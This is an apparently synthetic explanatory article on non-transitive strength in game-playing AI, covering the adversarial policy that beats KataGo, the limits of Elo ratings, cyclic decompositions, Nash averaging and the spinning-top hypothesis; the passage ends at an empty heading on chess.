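# Non-transitive strength and exploitability in game-playing AI

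## Policies, win rates and the idea of a strongest player

In a competitive game, strength is non-transitive when player A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. A player's exploitability is how much more an opponent built to beat it can win from it than from a perfect player. Both terms apply to any player, including programs that learn the game.

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround area with black and white stones, provides a well-documented case of both non-transitive strength and exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting the team estimates is well above the level of the best human players. A member of the team who was a novice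 at Go then beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also ran the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

Beginners beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats beginners and, by the available estimates, the best professionals. The games against humans are a flawed test because the adversary chooses its moves by predicting its opponent's replies with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a beginner. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary would not have won many more games with a better model.

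### Policies and payoffs

A policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, that chooses a move in every situation a game can produce. "Always play rock" is a policy for rock-paper-scissors, and so is "choose a move by rolling a die". KataGo at one fixed setting is a policy for Go, and giving it more time to calculate makes it, strictly speaking, a different policy.

The win rate of policy A against policy B is the share of their games that A wins, counting a draw as half a win. A beats B if this share is above one half. A win rate is therefore always defined for a pair of players. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) start from this point in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, where they describe a game such as chess or poker abstractly as a function that takes two agents and returns an evaluation. Calling a player "strong" without naming an opponent leaves out one of the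 two inputs, so something else has to take its place.

Scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 is often more convenient. Under this scoring, φ(A, B) is A's average score against B. If A's win rate is p, then φ(A, B) = 2p − 1, so the adversary's 97.3% becomes a score of 0.946. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) defines such a game as symmetric if both players choose from the same set of strategies and φ(A, B) = −φ(B, A). A single game of Go is not quite symmetric because Black moves first, but a match in which each player takes Black half the time is symmetric.

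The payoff table for rock-paper-scissors is small enough to write out in full. Each entry is the score of the policy on the left against the policy at the top.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. The best response to "always rock" is "always paper". "Always paper" is also the best response to a player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against that player, it wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for a win rate of 62.5% if a draw counts as half a win.

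If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then on average paper scores r − s, rock scores s − p, and scissors scores p − r. These scores add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and that move exploits the opponent. All three are zero only when r = p = s = 1/3. Against that policy, every move wins a third of the games, draws a third and loses a third. Any mix of moves also scores zero, because its score is an average of the three.

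Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone, as when both players in rock-paper-scissors choose evenly at random. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. To see why, suppose policies A and B are in equilibrium. The first player could copy B and score zero on average, so A must score at least zero against B. By the same reasoning, B must score at least zero against A, so both score exactly zero. Since the second player can't gain by switching from B, no policy scores above zero on average against A, and A's average win rate is therefore never below 50%.

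The "strongest" player of rock-paper-scissors can mean the one with the best average against a particular group of opponents or the one that is safest against all opponents, and these are different policies. The even mix is the safest, with an average win rate of 50% against any opponent if a draw counts as half a win, but it can't do better than that even against someone who always plays rock. Suppose 60% of a club's members always play rock, 20% always play paper and 20% always play scissors. "Always paper" has a win rate of 70% there, and the even mix has 50%. If the rock players all switch to scissors and the scissors players to rock, the win rate of "always paper" falls to 30%, while the even mix still has 50%. "Always paper" would drop from the top of the club's league table to the bottom without any change in how it plays.

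Go also has a policy that no opponent can beat on average. It needs no randomness, because both players see the whole board and move in turn. In principle, one could find the best move in each position by working backwards from every finished game, but Go has too many positions for anyone to do this in practice. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 10^172 possible states. Every Go program, including KataGo, falls short of perfect play, and it is hard to tell from a program's results against ordinary opponents how far short it falls, or in which positions.

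### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones do not move afterwards. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy string captures it and takes it off the board. In the British Go Association's *How to Play*, a group is several strings of one colour lying close together.

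A group is alive if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone in either one would have no liberties. If living enemy stones surround a group that cannot make two eyes, the group is dead, which means its owner cannot save it, even if it stays on the board for many more moves.

The ko rule stops two players from capturing and recapturing the same single stone forever by making the second player move elsewhere before taking back the stone. The broader superko rule bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

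A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only those stones enclose. White receives a few extra points, the komi, for moving second. In Wang and colleagues' games the komi was 6.5, and the half point rules out ties. Beginners often learn territory scoring instead, which counts enclosed empty points and captured stones and gives almost the same result. When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places up to nine handicap stones before White's first move.

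Human Go players usually finish a game early and agree on which stones are dead. A program that plays itself millions of times needs rules that don't depend on such an agreement. Such programs usually use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which Tromp's *The game of Go* sets out in ten short clauses. These rules score the board as it stands, so a dead stone still counts if it hasn't been captured. KataGo trained on versions of these rules. The tests against the adversary used a version that removes dead stones only from areas an algorithm can prove safe.

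### How an AlphaZero-style program plays and learns

KataGo follows a design that DeepMind introduced with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a single number that estimates the result of the game. The network can play on its own by drawing a move from these probabilities, which researchers call playing without search.

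Normally the program searches first. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step, or playout, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it arrives at a position the tree does not yet contain; the program adds that position, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path. At every fork the playout takes the move c with the highest value of

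V(c) + k · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate over all positions examined so far below move c, P(c) is the probability the network gave the move, N(c) is the number of earlier playouts through it, and N is the total for all moves from the same position. The constant k is 1.1 in KataGo, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced the program. The first term favours moves with high average estimates. The second is a bonus for moves that have a high network probability but few playouts. After searching, the program chooses its move according to how many playouts went through each candidate.

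Search effort is usually measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before a move. With one visit, the program does no search. More visits generally make it stronger, but the network influences which moves receive them. After 100 playouts from a position, an untried move with a network probability of 2% has a bonus of 0.22, while one with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.011 and may go unexamined for a very long time. This selectivity makes the search efficient. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and defeated Stockfish, a conventional chess program that examined 70 million. The search also uses the same network for both sides, so it assumes that the opponent will reply as the program itself would.

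Training is by self-play. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays games against itself, searching before each move. For every position it stores the search's final distribution over moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, z. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the network's estimate of the result and p its move probabilities. The first term pulls the estimate towards what actually happened, the second pulls the probabilities towards what the search preferred, and the third merely discourages large weights θ. Since the search is usually a better player than the bare network, copying it improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

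AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, and it won 60 of 100 Go games against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program. The training procedure carries over from game to game, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. KataGo's original training run used about 4.2 million games and took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors.

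Wu also tested for progress by requiring a new version of the network to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before it could take over generating self-play games. This test is reasonable if beating the current version means getting better in general. Balduzzi and colleagues write that self-play produces agents of increasing strength if the game is approximately transitive, and that otherwise it is unclear against whom the agents should be improving. In rock-paper-scissors, paper would pass Wu's test against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors, so after three promotions the program would be playing rock again.

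### What the case of KataGo leaves to explain

The same condition appears, less visibly, in the evidence that KataGo is superhuman. Wang and colleagues reach that conclusion through a chain of comparisons that starts with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the strongest living player at least 90% of the time. (The 20 wins alone support a win rate of about 83% or more against those four, at 95% confidence.) They then link ELF OpenGo to KataGo through games between programs, using Elo ratings, which predict win rates from a single number per player. They estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is stronger than every human beyond 128 visits. The adversary played against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

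Each link in this chain assumes that strength is one quantity, and that assumption fails badly for the adversary. The estimate is still worth keeping, because a slightly earlier KataGo network, playing without search on a public server, performed at about the level of some of Europe's top 100 players, and searching thousands of visits per move is very unlikely to make it worse against ordinary human play. But the same kind of calculation, applied to the adversary's own results, would give the adversary a champion's rating, even though a novice beat it twice.

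The table for rock-paper-scissors could in principle be extended to Go, with a row and a column for every policy that can play the game. The full table would show whether the policies can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. The lowest entry in the row of a strong policy like KataGo would show how badly it can lose to an opponent built to beat it. Even when a perfect ranking exists, a policy ranked near the top can lose badly to such an opponent. In a game where each player names a whole number up to a million and the higher number wins, policies that always name the same number can be ranked by that number, but each of them, except the one that names a million, loses every game to its best response.

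## What non-transitivity is and how it is measured

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call a game fully transitive if, for any three players, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. They call it fully cyclic if all the players fit into one ring in which each beats the next. They argue that real games lie between these extremes.

A single upset can complete a cycle, so the existence of a cycle doesn't show how well a ranking describes the other results. Suppose ten players each beat everyone ranked below them, except that the tenth beats the first. By this definition the game is fully cyclic, although 44 of its 45 pairings agree with the ranking. The adversary's win over KataGo is an upset of this kind, because the adversary plays like a beginner against ordinary opponents.

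Results can also fail to fit a list of ratings even when they contain no cycle. The table shows two sets of win rates for three policies. The sets differ only in the match between A and C.

| | Cycle | Uneven order |
|---|---|---|
| **A's win rate against B** | 70% | 70% |
| **B's win rate against C** | 70% | 70% |
| **A's win rate against C** | 40% | 55% |

In the cycle, C beats A 60% of the time, so any ranking of the three places at least one player above another that usually beats it. In the uneven order, the ranking A, B, C places the usual winner of each match higher. But A has a smaller advantage over C than over B, even though B usually beats C, so the three results cannot all fit a scale on which a wider gap means a higher win rate.

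Too few games can make an uneven order look like a cycle. If the right-hand column gives the true win rates and each pair plays 20 games, there is about a one-in-four chance that C wins more than half its games against A, and the results will then usually form a cycle.

### What Elo ratings assume

The most common rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player one number, r, and predicts A's win rate against B as

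p̂(A, B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)).

A's predicted score, p̂, depends only on the difference in ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game, A's rating changes by K · (S − p̂), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the opposite amount. With K = 32, one of the values Elo chose, a 76% favourite gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. As *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out, this method doesn't require every player to play every other.

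The formula assumes that odds multiply. A 70% win rate means odds of 7 to 3. If A has those odds against B, and B has them against C, then under Elo A must have odds of 49 to 9 against C, or 84%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly if and only if every three players satisfy

log [p(A,B)/p(B,A)] + log [p(B,C)/p(C,B)] + log [p(C,A)/p(A,C)] = 0.

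In other words, the three odds must multiply to 1. They multiply to 8.2 in the cycle and 4.5 in the uneven order.

Elo still produces ratings when this condition fails. If all pairs play equally often, the ratings settle where each player's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. For the cycle, the ratings are about +23, 0 and −23, which predict that A beats C 57% of the time rather than the actual 40%. For the uneven order, they are about +60, 0 and −60, which rank the players correctly but predict that A beats C 67% of the time rather than the actual 55%.

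Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can rank players in the wrong order even in a fully transitive game. Suppose player 1 has a 55% win rate against both player 2 and player 3, and player 2 has a 95% win rate against player 3. Player 1 beats both opponents more often than not, but its average win rate is only 55%. Player 2 averages 70% because it beats player 3 so often, and it gets the highest rating.

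The ratings also depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the odds don't multiply as Elo assumes, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, however many games the players complete. In the cycle above, each policy can rank first without any change in how the three play. If A and C never meet, A ends up 147 points above B, and B 147 above C. If A and B never meet, the order is B, C, A. If B and C never meet, it is C, A, B.

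Hamilton and colleagues also prove that any fixed schedule linking all the players has exactly one set of final ratings. Stable ratings are therefore not evidence that a single scale can describe the players' strength. For example, the Go adversary got its beginner's grade on a server where it wasn't playing KataGo.

### Splitting a game into ratings and cycles

Even when a table of win rates doesn't fit one scale, part of it does. To separate that part from the rest, we subtract one half from each win rate to get the policy's margin. A win rate of 70% becomes +0.2, and one of 40% becomes −0.1.

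Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if each policy can be given a rating f such that A's margin against B is f(A) − f(B). This is much stricter than requiring a consistent order. They call a game cyclic if each policy's margins average to zero over all opponents. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

The transitive part comes from rating each policy by its average margin. Here is the cycle from the first table, with margins instead of win rates.

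| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.033 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| **C** | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.033 |

The ratings are +0.033, 0 and −0.033. They predict margins of 0.033 for A against B, 0.033 for B against C and 0.067 for A against C, so A should beat C about 57% of the time. It actually wins 40%. Subtracting the predicted margins from the real ones leaves

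- A against B: 0.2 − 0.033 = 0.167
- B against C: 0.2 − 0.033 = 0.167
- C against A: 0.1 + 0.067 = 0.167

The remainder is a perfect cycle, equivalent to three policies that each beat the next 66.7% of the time.

The same steps work for any number of policies. The ratings always sum to zero, because each match adds a margin to one player's total and subtracts it from the other's. With n policies, A's predicted margins therefore sum to n times its rating. A's rating is its total actual margin divided by n, so the predicted and actual totals are equal, and A's remainders sum to zero. For this to work, the average must include the policy's own entry. Leaving it out would give ratings of +0.05, 0 and −0.05, and A's remainders would no longer sum to zero.

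The squared margins of the two parts add up to those of the original game, so the cyclic part's share of the total measures how cyclic the game is. In the example, the squared margins of the three matches total 0.09, and the cyclic part accounts for 0.083 of that, or 93%.

A game can have a large cyclic part without a true cycle. The uneven order has no cycle, but the same calculation assigns about half of the squared margins to the cyclic part. Even in the game where the higher number always wins, which has a perfect ranking, the share is about a third, because the differences between ratings cannot all equal one half, as certain wins would require. For this reason, Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, separate the two ideas and describe the cyclic part as a combination of a small number of elementary cycles.

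The converse does hold, so a game with finitely many policies and only a cyclic part contains a cycle of wins unless every match is a tie. If a match isn't a tie, one policy loses it. That policy's margins sum to zero, so it must also beat another policy, which must beat another in turn. Following these wins eventually leads back to a policy already on the path.

The split also depends on which policies are in the table. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) notes that a plain average treats every opponent as equally likely. Balduzzi and colleagues make this weighting explicit by averaging over a probability distribution on policies. Changing the distribution changes both the ratings and the remainder.

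### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each policy is a point in a disc, with coordinates (v₁, v₂), and its margin against a policy at (w₁, w₂) is

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from the first to the second, measured anticlockwise. A policy therefore beats every policy less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to every policy less than half a turn behind. Policies further from the centre win and lose by larger margins, and the policy at the centre ties with every other, like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors. The game is cyclic because every opponent has a counterpart on the opposite side of the disc, against which the margin is equal and opposite.

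Three points evenly spaced on a circle around the centre form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If each point is 0.44 from the centre, each margin is 0.167, the same as the remainder in the worked example.

Players from only part of a disc can appear to form a ranking. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a finite set of players in a disc game is fully cyclic if the centre lies inside the shape they span, and fully transitive if it lies outside. Players who span less than half a turn around the centre are therefore perfectly ordered until a player from the far side joins. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that a policy that appears worse than the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary, a table of results for KataGo and human players would have looked like an ordinary ranking.

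In their 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues added a disc term to Elo. Each player gets two extra numbers, and the predicted log-odds are the difference in ratings plus the disc-game formula. They tested this on seven versions of AlphaGo and an unrelated Go program, Zen. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, had already found a cycle among Zen and two of those versions, one with a value network (V) and one with a policy network (P).

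| | Observed | Elo | Elo with a disc term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V against P** | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| **P against Zen** | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| **Zen against V** | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. A model with two more numbers per player will almost always fit the same table more closely, so its better fit is weaker evidence than Elo's mistakes. The cycle also depends on Zen's 60% against V, the least certain of the three results.

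### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose Nash averaging, which rates policies without treating every opponent as equally important. It uses a game in which two players each pick a policy from the table, possibly at random, and the two policies then play each other. An equilibrium of this game assigns a probability to each policy. A policy's Nash average is its average margin against the policies in the table, weighted by these probabilities.

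For the cycle, let the weights of A, B and C be a, b and c. B's average margin is 0.2c − 0.2a, which is zero if a = c. A's is 0.2b − 0.1c, which is zero if b is half of c. The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. C's average is then zero as well, so neither person can gain by picking differently, and all three policies have a Nash average of zero. B's smaller weight doesn't make it the weakest. A's losses to C are narrow, so a small amount of B is enough to make up for them. (Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds instead of margins, which changes the weights slightly, to about 0.40, 0.19 and 0.40.)

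Plain averages change when someone adds copies of a policy to the table.

| | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B and C** | +0.033 | 0 | −0.033 | A |
| **One extra copy of C** | 0 | +0.05 | −0.025 | B |
| **Three extra copies of A** | +0.017 | −0.1 | +0.033 | C |

The extra copies of A help C because C beats A. In all three rows, the combined Nash weights are still 0.4 for A and its copies, 0.2 for B, and 0.4 for C and its copies, because someone choosing from the table gains nothing from having several identical options. Any division of the weight among copies is still an equilibrium, so Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, which gives each of four copies of A a weight of 0.1. Copies matter in practice because a training run can produce hundreds of versions of a network that play almost identically.

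Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 players, most of them programs, on 54 Atari video games. Human players tied for first place, although the usual averages had suggested that programs were better. They attribute the difference to the test suite having too many games that suit current programs.

If one policy beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight and rates the rest only on their results against it. In the uneven order, B's Nash average is −0.2 and C's is −0.05, so C rates above B despite losing to it 70% of the time. Small changes in win rates can also shift the weights sharply. In the cycle, if C's win rate against A drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, A's weight goes from about one half to 1 and C's from about one half to 0. An opponent missing from the table, such as the Go adversary before 2022, has no influence on the weights.

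### How many games it takes to establish a cycle

Suppose three policies are equally likely to beat one another, and each pair plays a match of an odd number of games without draws. Two of the eight equally likely sets of match winners form a cycle, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time, no matter how many games each pair plays. Among 40 such policies there are 9,880 groups of three, and about 2,470 of them would appear to be cycles. Policies from the same training run are often nearly equal, so a large table of their results will contain many cycles that arise by chance.

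Playing more games makes a real difference between two policies easier to detect. An observed win rate of 60% over 100 games is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, at 95% confidence. Over 400 games, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. A cycle is only as well established as its least certain match, and a search for cycles in a large table will mostly find matches whose apparent winner was decided by chance. The three policies in a cycle found this way should therefore play each other again, and only the new games should count.

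Statistical tests can check a whole table of results at once. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test whether results depart cyclically from an additive scale. When the number of players is fixed, their tests detect such departures considerably more often than the classical Kendall–Smith test, which counts three-way cycles. They also report substantial intransitivity in real data where earlier analyses missed it. However, a transitive order whose margins don't add up also has a cyclic part, so rejecting an additive scale doesn't by itself prove that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

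Small errors in the payoff table do limited damage to Nash averaging. Tuyls and colleagues prove that if every payoff is accurate to within ε, no player can gain more than 2ε in the real game by departing from an equilibrium of the estimated game. If margins are accurate to within 0.02, for example, the most a player could gain is 0.04. This bound applies to the policies in the table. It limits how much the mix can lose, but the weights themselves may still be far off.

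### Chess and StarCraft II

Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games are mostly transitive, but that their win rates don't add up as Elo assumes. Their model gives each player a strength, s, and a consistency, k. The log-odds of A beating B are

k_A · k_B · (s_A − s_B).

If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and higher consistency makes the result more predictable. The model fits the uneven order exactly if the strengths are evenly spaced and B's consistency is about eight times that of A and C. B reliably loses to A and beats C, while A and C are close to even.

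The model is a disc game. A player with negative consistency can create a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They call a game transitive if the largest disc game in its sum is transitive.

They fitted the model to more than 4.7 million chess games between over 40,000 players on the website Lichess, and more than 1.7 million games of the strategy video game StarCraft II between 20,000 tournament players. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, every consistency was positive, so the fitted game was fully transitive. With thresholds of 60 and 70 games, it still had a strong transitive part. StarCraft II was less transitive than chess even with a threshold of 200 games, although they conclude that it is transitive too.

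The change with the number of games is good evidence that many apparent cycles in chess are noise. The conclusion about real games in general is less secure, because a single disc game can miss a sizeable cycle. In Bertrand and colleagues' own simulations of an equal mix of a transitive game and a cyclic one, a single disc game had a mean squared error of 0.034, hardly better than Elo's 0.036. With two disc games, the error fell to 0.0025.

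The chess data are also unlikely to show an upset like the Go adversary's, because they cover only games between players rated above 2400 and players rated above 2200. A beginner who had one trick that beat strong players would never appear. The StarCraft II data combine games regardless of which faction each player chose, which may hide cycles between factions.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their model by hiding 20% of the entries in tables from a range of games, mostly played between programs, and trying to predict them. Averaged over all the games, the model predicted better than Elo with a disc term, despite using fewer numbers per player. Its advantage over Elo was largest in games that researchers already considered cyclic, such as a simplified form of poker.

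### Recent rating methods that allow for cycles

Elo is still widely used for game-playing programs, and recent methods are mostly designed to keep its simplicity. *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) introduces Elo-RCC, which sorts players into categories and learns how much better or worse each category does against the others than the ratings predict. Like Elo, it updates after every game. One motivating example is the card game *Hearthstone*, where some deck types counter others. Estimating results between categories takes far less data than estimating them for every pair of players, but an opponent that beats only one particular program would not fit well into any category.

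Later work has built on Nash averaging. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists insensitivity to clones as a main attraction of game-theoretic ratings, meaning that adding a copy of an agent, with the same results, does not change the order of the others. *Deviation Ratings* proposes a more general method that keeps this property.

Another approach, α-Rank, models a population of players who usually all use the same policy. Occasionally the population switches to another policy, more often to one that beats the current one. Each policy's score is the share of time the population spends on it in the long run. When policies beat each other in a cycle, the population keeps moving among them, so they share the score. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) uses this method because Elo cannot represent rock-paper-scissors relations. It ranks combinations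 of policies trained for several styles of play, using payoffs estimated by simulation.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the α-Rank scores of 56 versions of AlphaZero saved during its chess training. The version saved 99.4% of the way through has the highest score, 0.39, but the one from 93.9% is second with 0.22, ahead of the one from 98.7% with 0.19. If the top version clearly beat all the others, it would have almost all of the total score. Either some late versions beat each other in a cycle, or they are too close in strength for the estimated win rates to distinguish them.

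## How common cycles are in real games

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in most games people enjoy playing, cycles are much rarer among strong players than among middling ones. They picture a game's policies as a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Height represents a policy's general strength, and the width at each height represents how much the policies there beat one another in cycles.

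Czarnecki and colleagues base their reasoning on what keeps people interested in a game. Practice has to improve results, so better players must usually beat worse ones. A game also needs styles that do well against some opponents and badly against others, such as chess openings that work only against certain other openings. They argue that style matters less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. Few policies are at the lowest level, because a policy has to play badly on purpose to lose to everyone.

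### Layers

The exact version of the hypothesis divides a game's policies into layers, numbered from the strongest down. The layers must meet these conditions:

- Every policy belongs to exactly one layer.
- Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one.
- Going down from the top, the layers never shrink until some layer z, and never grow after it.

A cycle must lie inside a single layer. If A beats B, B can't be in a higher layer than A, so following the wins around a cycle never leads to a higher layer. It can't lead to a lower one either, because the path ends where it began. (*JiangJun*, a 2023 study of Chinese chess discussed below, states that cycles typically do not occur within a layer, but under this definition they can't occur anywhere else.) Two policies that draw must also share a layer, because neither beats the other.

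Every finite game fits the definition if all its policies go into one layer, but a single layer does not distinguish policies by skill. At the other extreme, a game with a perfect ranking has as many layers as policies. The hypothesis is informative only if there are many layers and the ones near the top are small.

### Cycles made from signals

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in a large class of games. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through moves before either a win or a loss becomes impossible. A player who chooses among eight moves, for example, sends three bits. They show that in such a game, for any table of wins, draws and losses between 2^n policies (rounded down), some set of policies produces exactly those results. The only restriction is that a win for one policy must be a loss for the other.

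With two bits, the proof constructs four policies, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each contains the same table, fixed in advance, which gives the result for every pair of policies. Both players use their early moves to signal their numbers. They then look up the result for their pair and play the rest of the game to produce it, with one losing deliberately if necessary. If the table says that 00 beats 01, 01 beats 10, 10 beats 11 and 11 beats 00, the four policies form a cycle.

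For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues leave the centre point empty and split the rest of the board into two halves of 180 points. Each player fills one half and encodes a message in the order of the stones. There are 180! possible orders, enough for about 1,090 bits, which they round down to 1,000. After 360 moves with no captures, only the centre is empty and it is Black's turn. Black resigns if the table assigns the win to White, and otherwise plays in the centre, which takes White's last liberty and captures all 180 white stones.

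| Game | Bits each player can send | Policies that can produce any table |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock-paper-scissors** | 0 | 1 |
| **Noughts and crosses** | 5.58 | 47 |
| **Go** | at least 1,000 | at least 2^1000 |
| **StarCraft II, Dota 2 or Quake, limited to 10 minutes** | at least 36,000 | at least 2^36,000 |

Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, a number with 302 digits. The figure for video games assumes that players send one bit with each of 60 tiny actions a second. All these numbers are minimums. For example, rock-paper-scissors has a cycle of three even though the first move decides the game and leaves no room for signalling.

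The theorem shows that cycles exist, but not that capable players encounter them. Czarnecki and colleagues say that policies such as filling half a Go board without a fight and then resigning by agreement are very weak, and that people are unlikely to play them. They also say that the theorem doesn't prove the spinning-top shape.

But the policies in a cycle don't have to be weak. Three copies of KataGo could identify themselves through their choice among equally good opening moves, and resign by a rock-paper-scissors rule whenever they recognised each other. They would form a cycle and still be superhuman against nearly everyone else. The full game of Go therefore contains cycles well above the human level. Only a policy that never loses is safe from such cycles, because every member of a cycle loses to another member. These cycles don't appear in ordinary play because players who are trying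 to win don't resign by agreement.

### Nash clustering

Real games rarely divide neatly into layers, because one upset can join two layers. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore measure cycles with a looser method, Nash clustering. Like Nash averaging, it starts by finding an equilibrium, and takes the most even one if there are several. The policies with positive probability in that equilibrium form the first cluster. The method then removes them and repeats the process to form each later cluster, until no policies remain.

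Three policies in a rock-paper-scissors cycle form one cluster of three. Three policies in a perfect ranking form three clusters of one, because the best remaining policy takes all the probability each time. The size of a cluster measures non-transitivity at that level.

The clusters are ordered by strength, though less strictly than layers are. A cluster's equilibrium mix scores at least zero on average against every policy still in the table, including all those in later clusters, but a single policy from an earlier cluster can lose to one from a later cluster.

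### Tests on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to eight small board games and to StarCraft II. The board games included noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards. Even noughts and crosses has up to about 10^567 policies that behave differently, so they had to sample. For each board game they set up 2,000 policies:

- 950 searched up to nine moves ahead for a win.
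- 900 searched in the same way for a loss.
- 150 used Monte Carlo tree search, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations per move.

Each setting had 50 copies with different random seeds. Every pair of policies played twice, once with each moving first. Removing policies with identical results left about 1,000 per game on average.

All nine games showed the expected shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength. Several games that people don't normally play for fun did not show this shape. In Blotto, where each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and tries to win more fields than the other, the clusters grew as the policies got stronger. Bertrand and colleagues later fitted their disc-game model to the same tables. The model also separated the games usually considered transitive, including small-board Go and StarCraft II, from Blotto and a simplified poker.

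The sampling explains some of the shape. The narrow bottom appears partly because nearly half of the policies played to lose. The narrow tip may be partly due to the random seeds. In one of the main types of policy, a search that couldn't reach the end of the game made a random move instead, so copies with the same search depth differed only in their random moves. A search nine moves deep covers all of noughts and crosses, so it never moves at random, and its 50 copies should play identically. Strong policies may really have less room to differ, but these copies can't show whether strong players with different styles would form cycles.

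A random model gives another reason for caution. Czarnecki and colleagues give each policy a strength S, drawn from a bell curve, and set A's score against B to

S_A − S_B + W_AB,

where W_AB is random noise specific to that pair. This model also produces a spinning top. Most policies have roughly average strength, so that is where the noise has the most chances to create cycles. They offer the model as a possible explanation of real games. It also means that the shape can appear simply because a sample has more policies in the middle.

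The researchers found the shape in one game without sampling. In this game, players take turns to flip a bit that both can see, leave it alone, or end the game by guessing its value. With three turns each, there are only 161 policies, and the complete table has clusters of up to 40 policies. The shape is therefore not always a product of sampling, although the researchers designed this game to have it.

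The StarCraft II table instead uses 900 policies from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. That training repeatedly created new agents to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II. The early agents look as if they were trying to lose because every later agent had practised against them. Cycles began to appear when the training added "exploiters", agents meant to find weaknesses in other agents.

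### Human chess and Chinese chess

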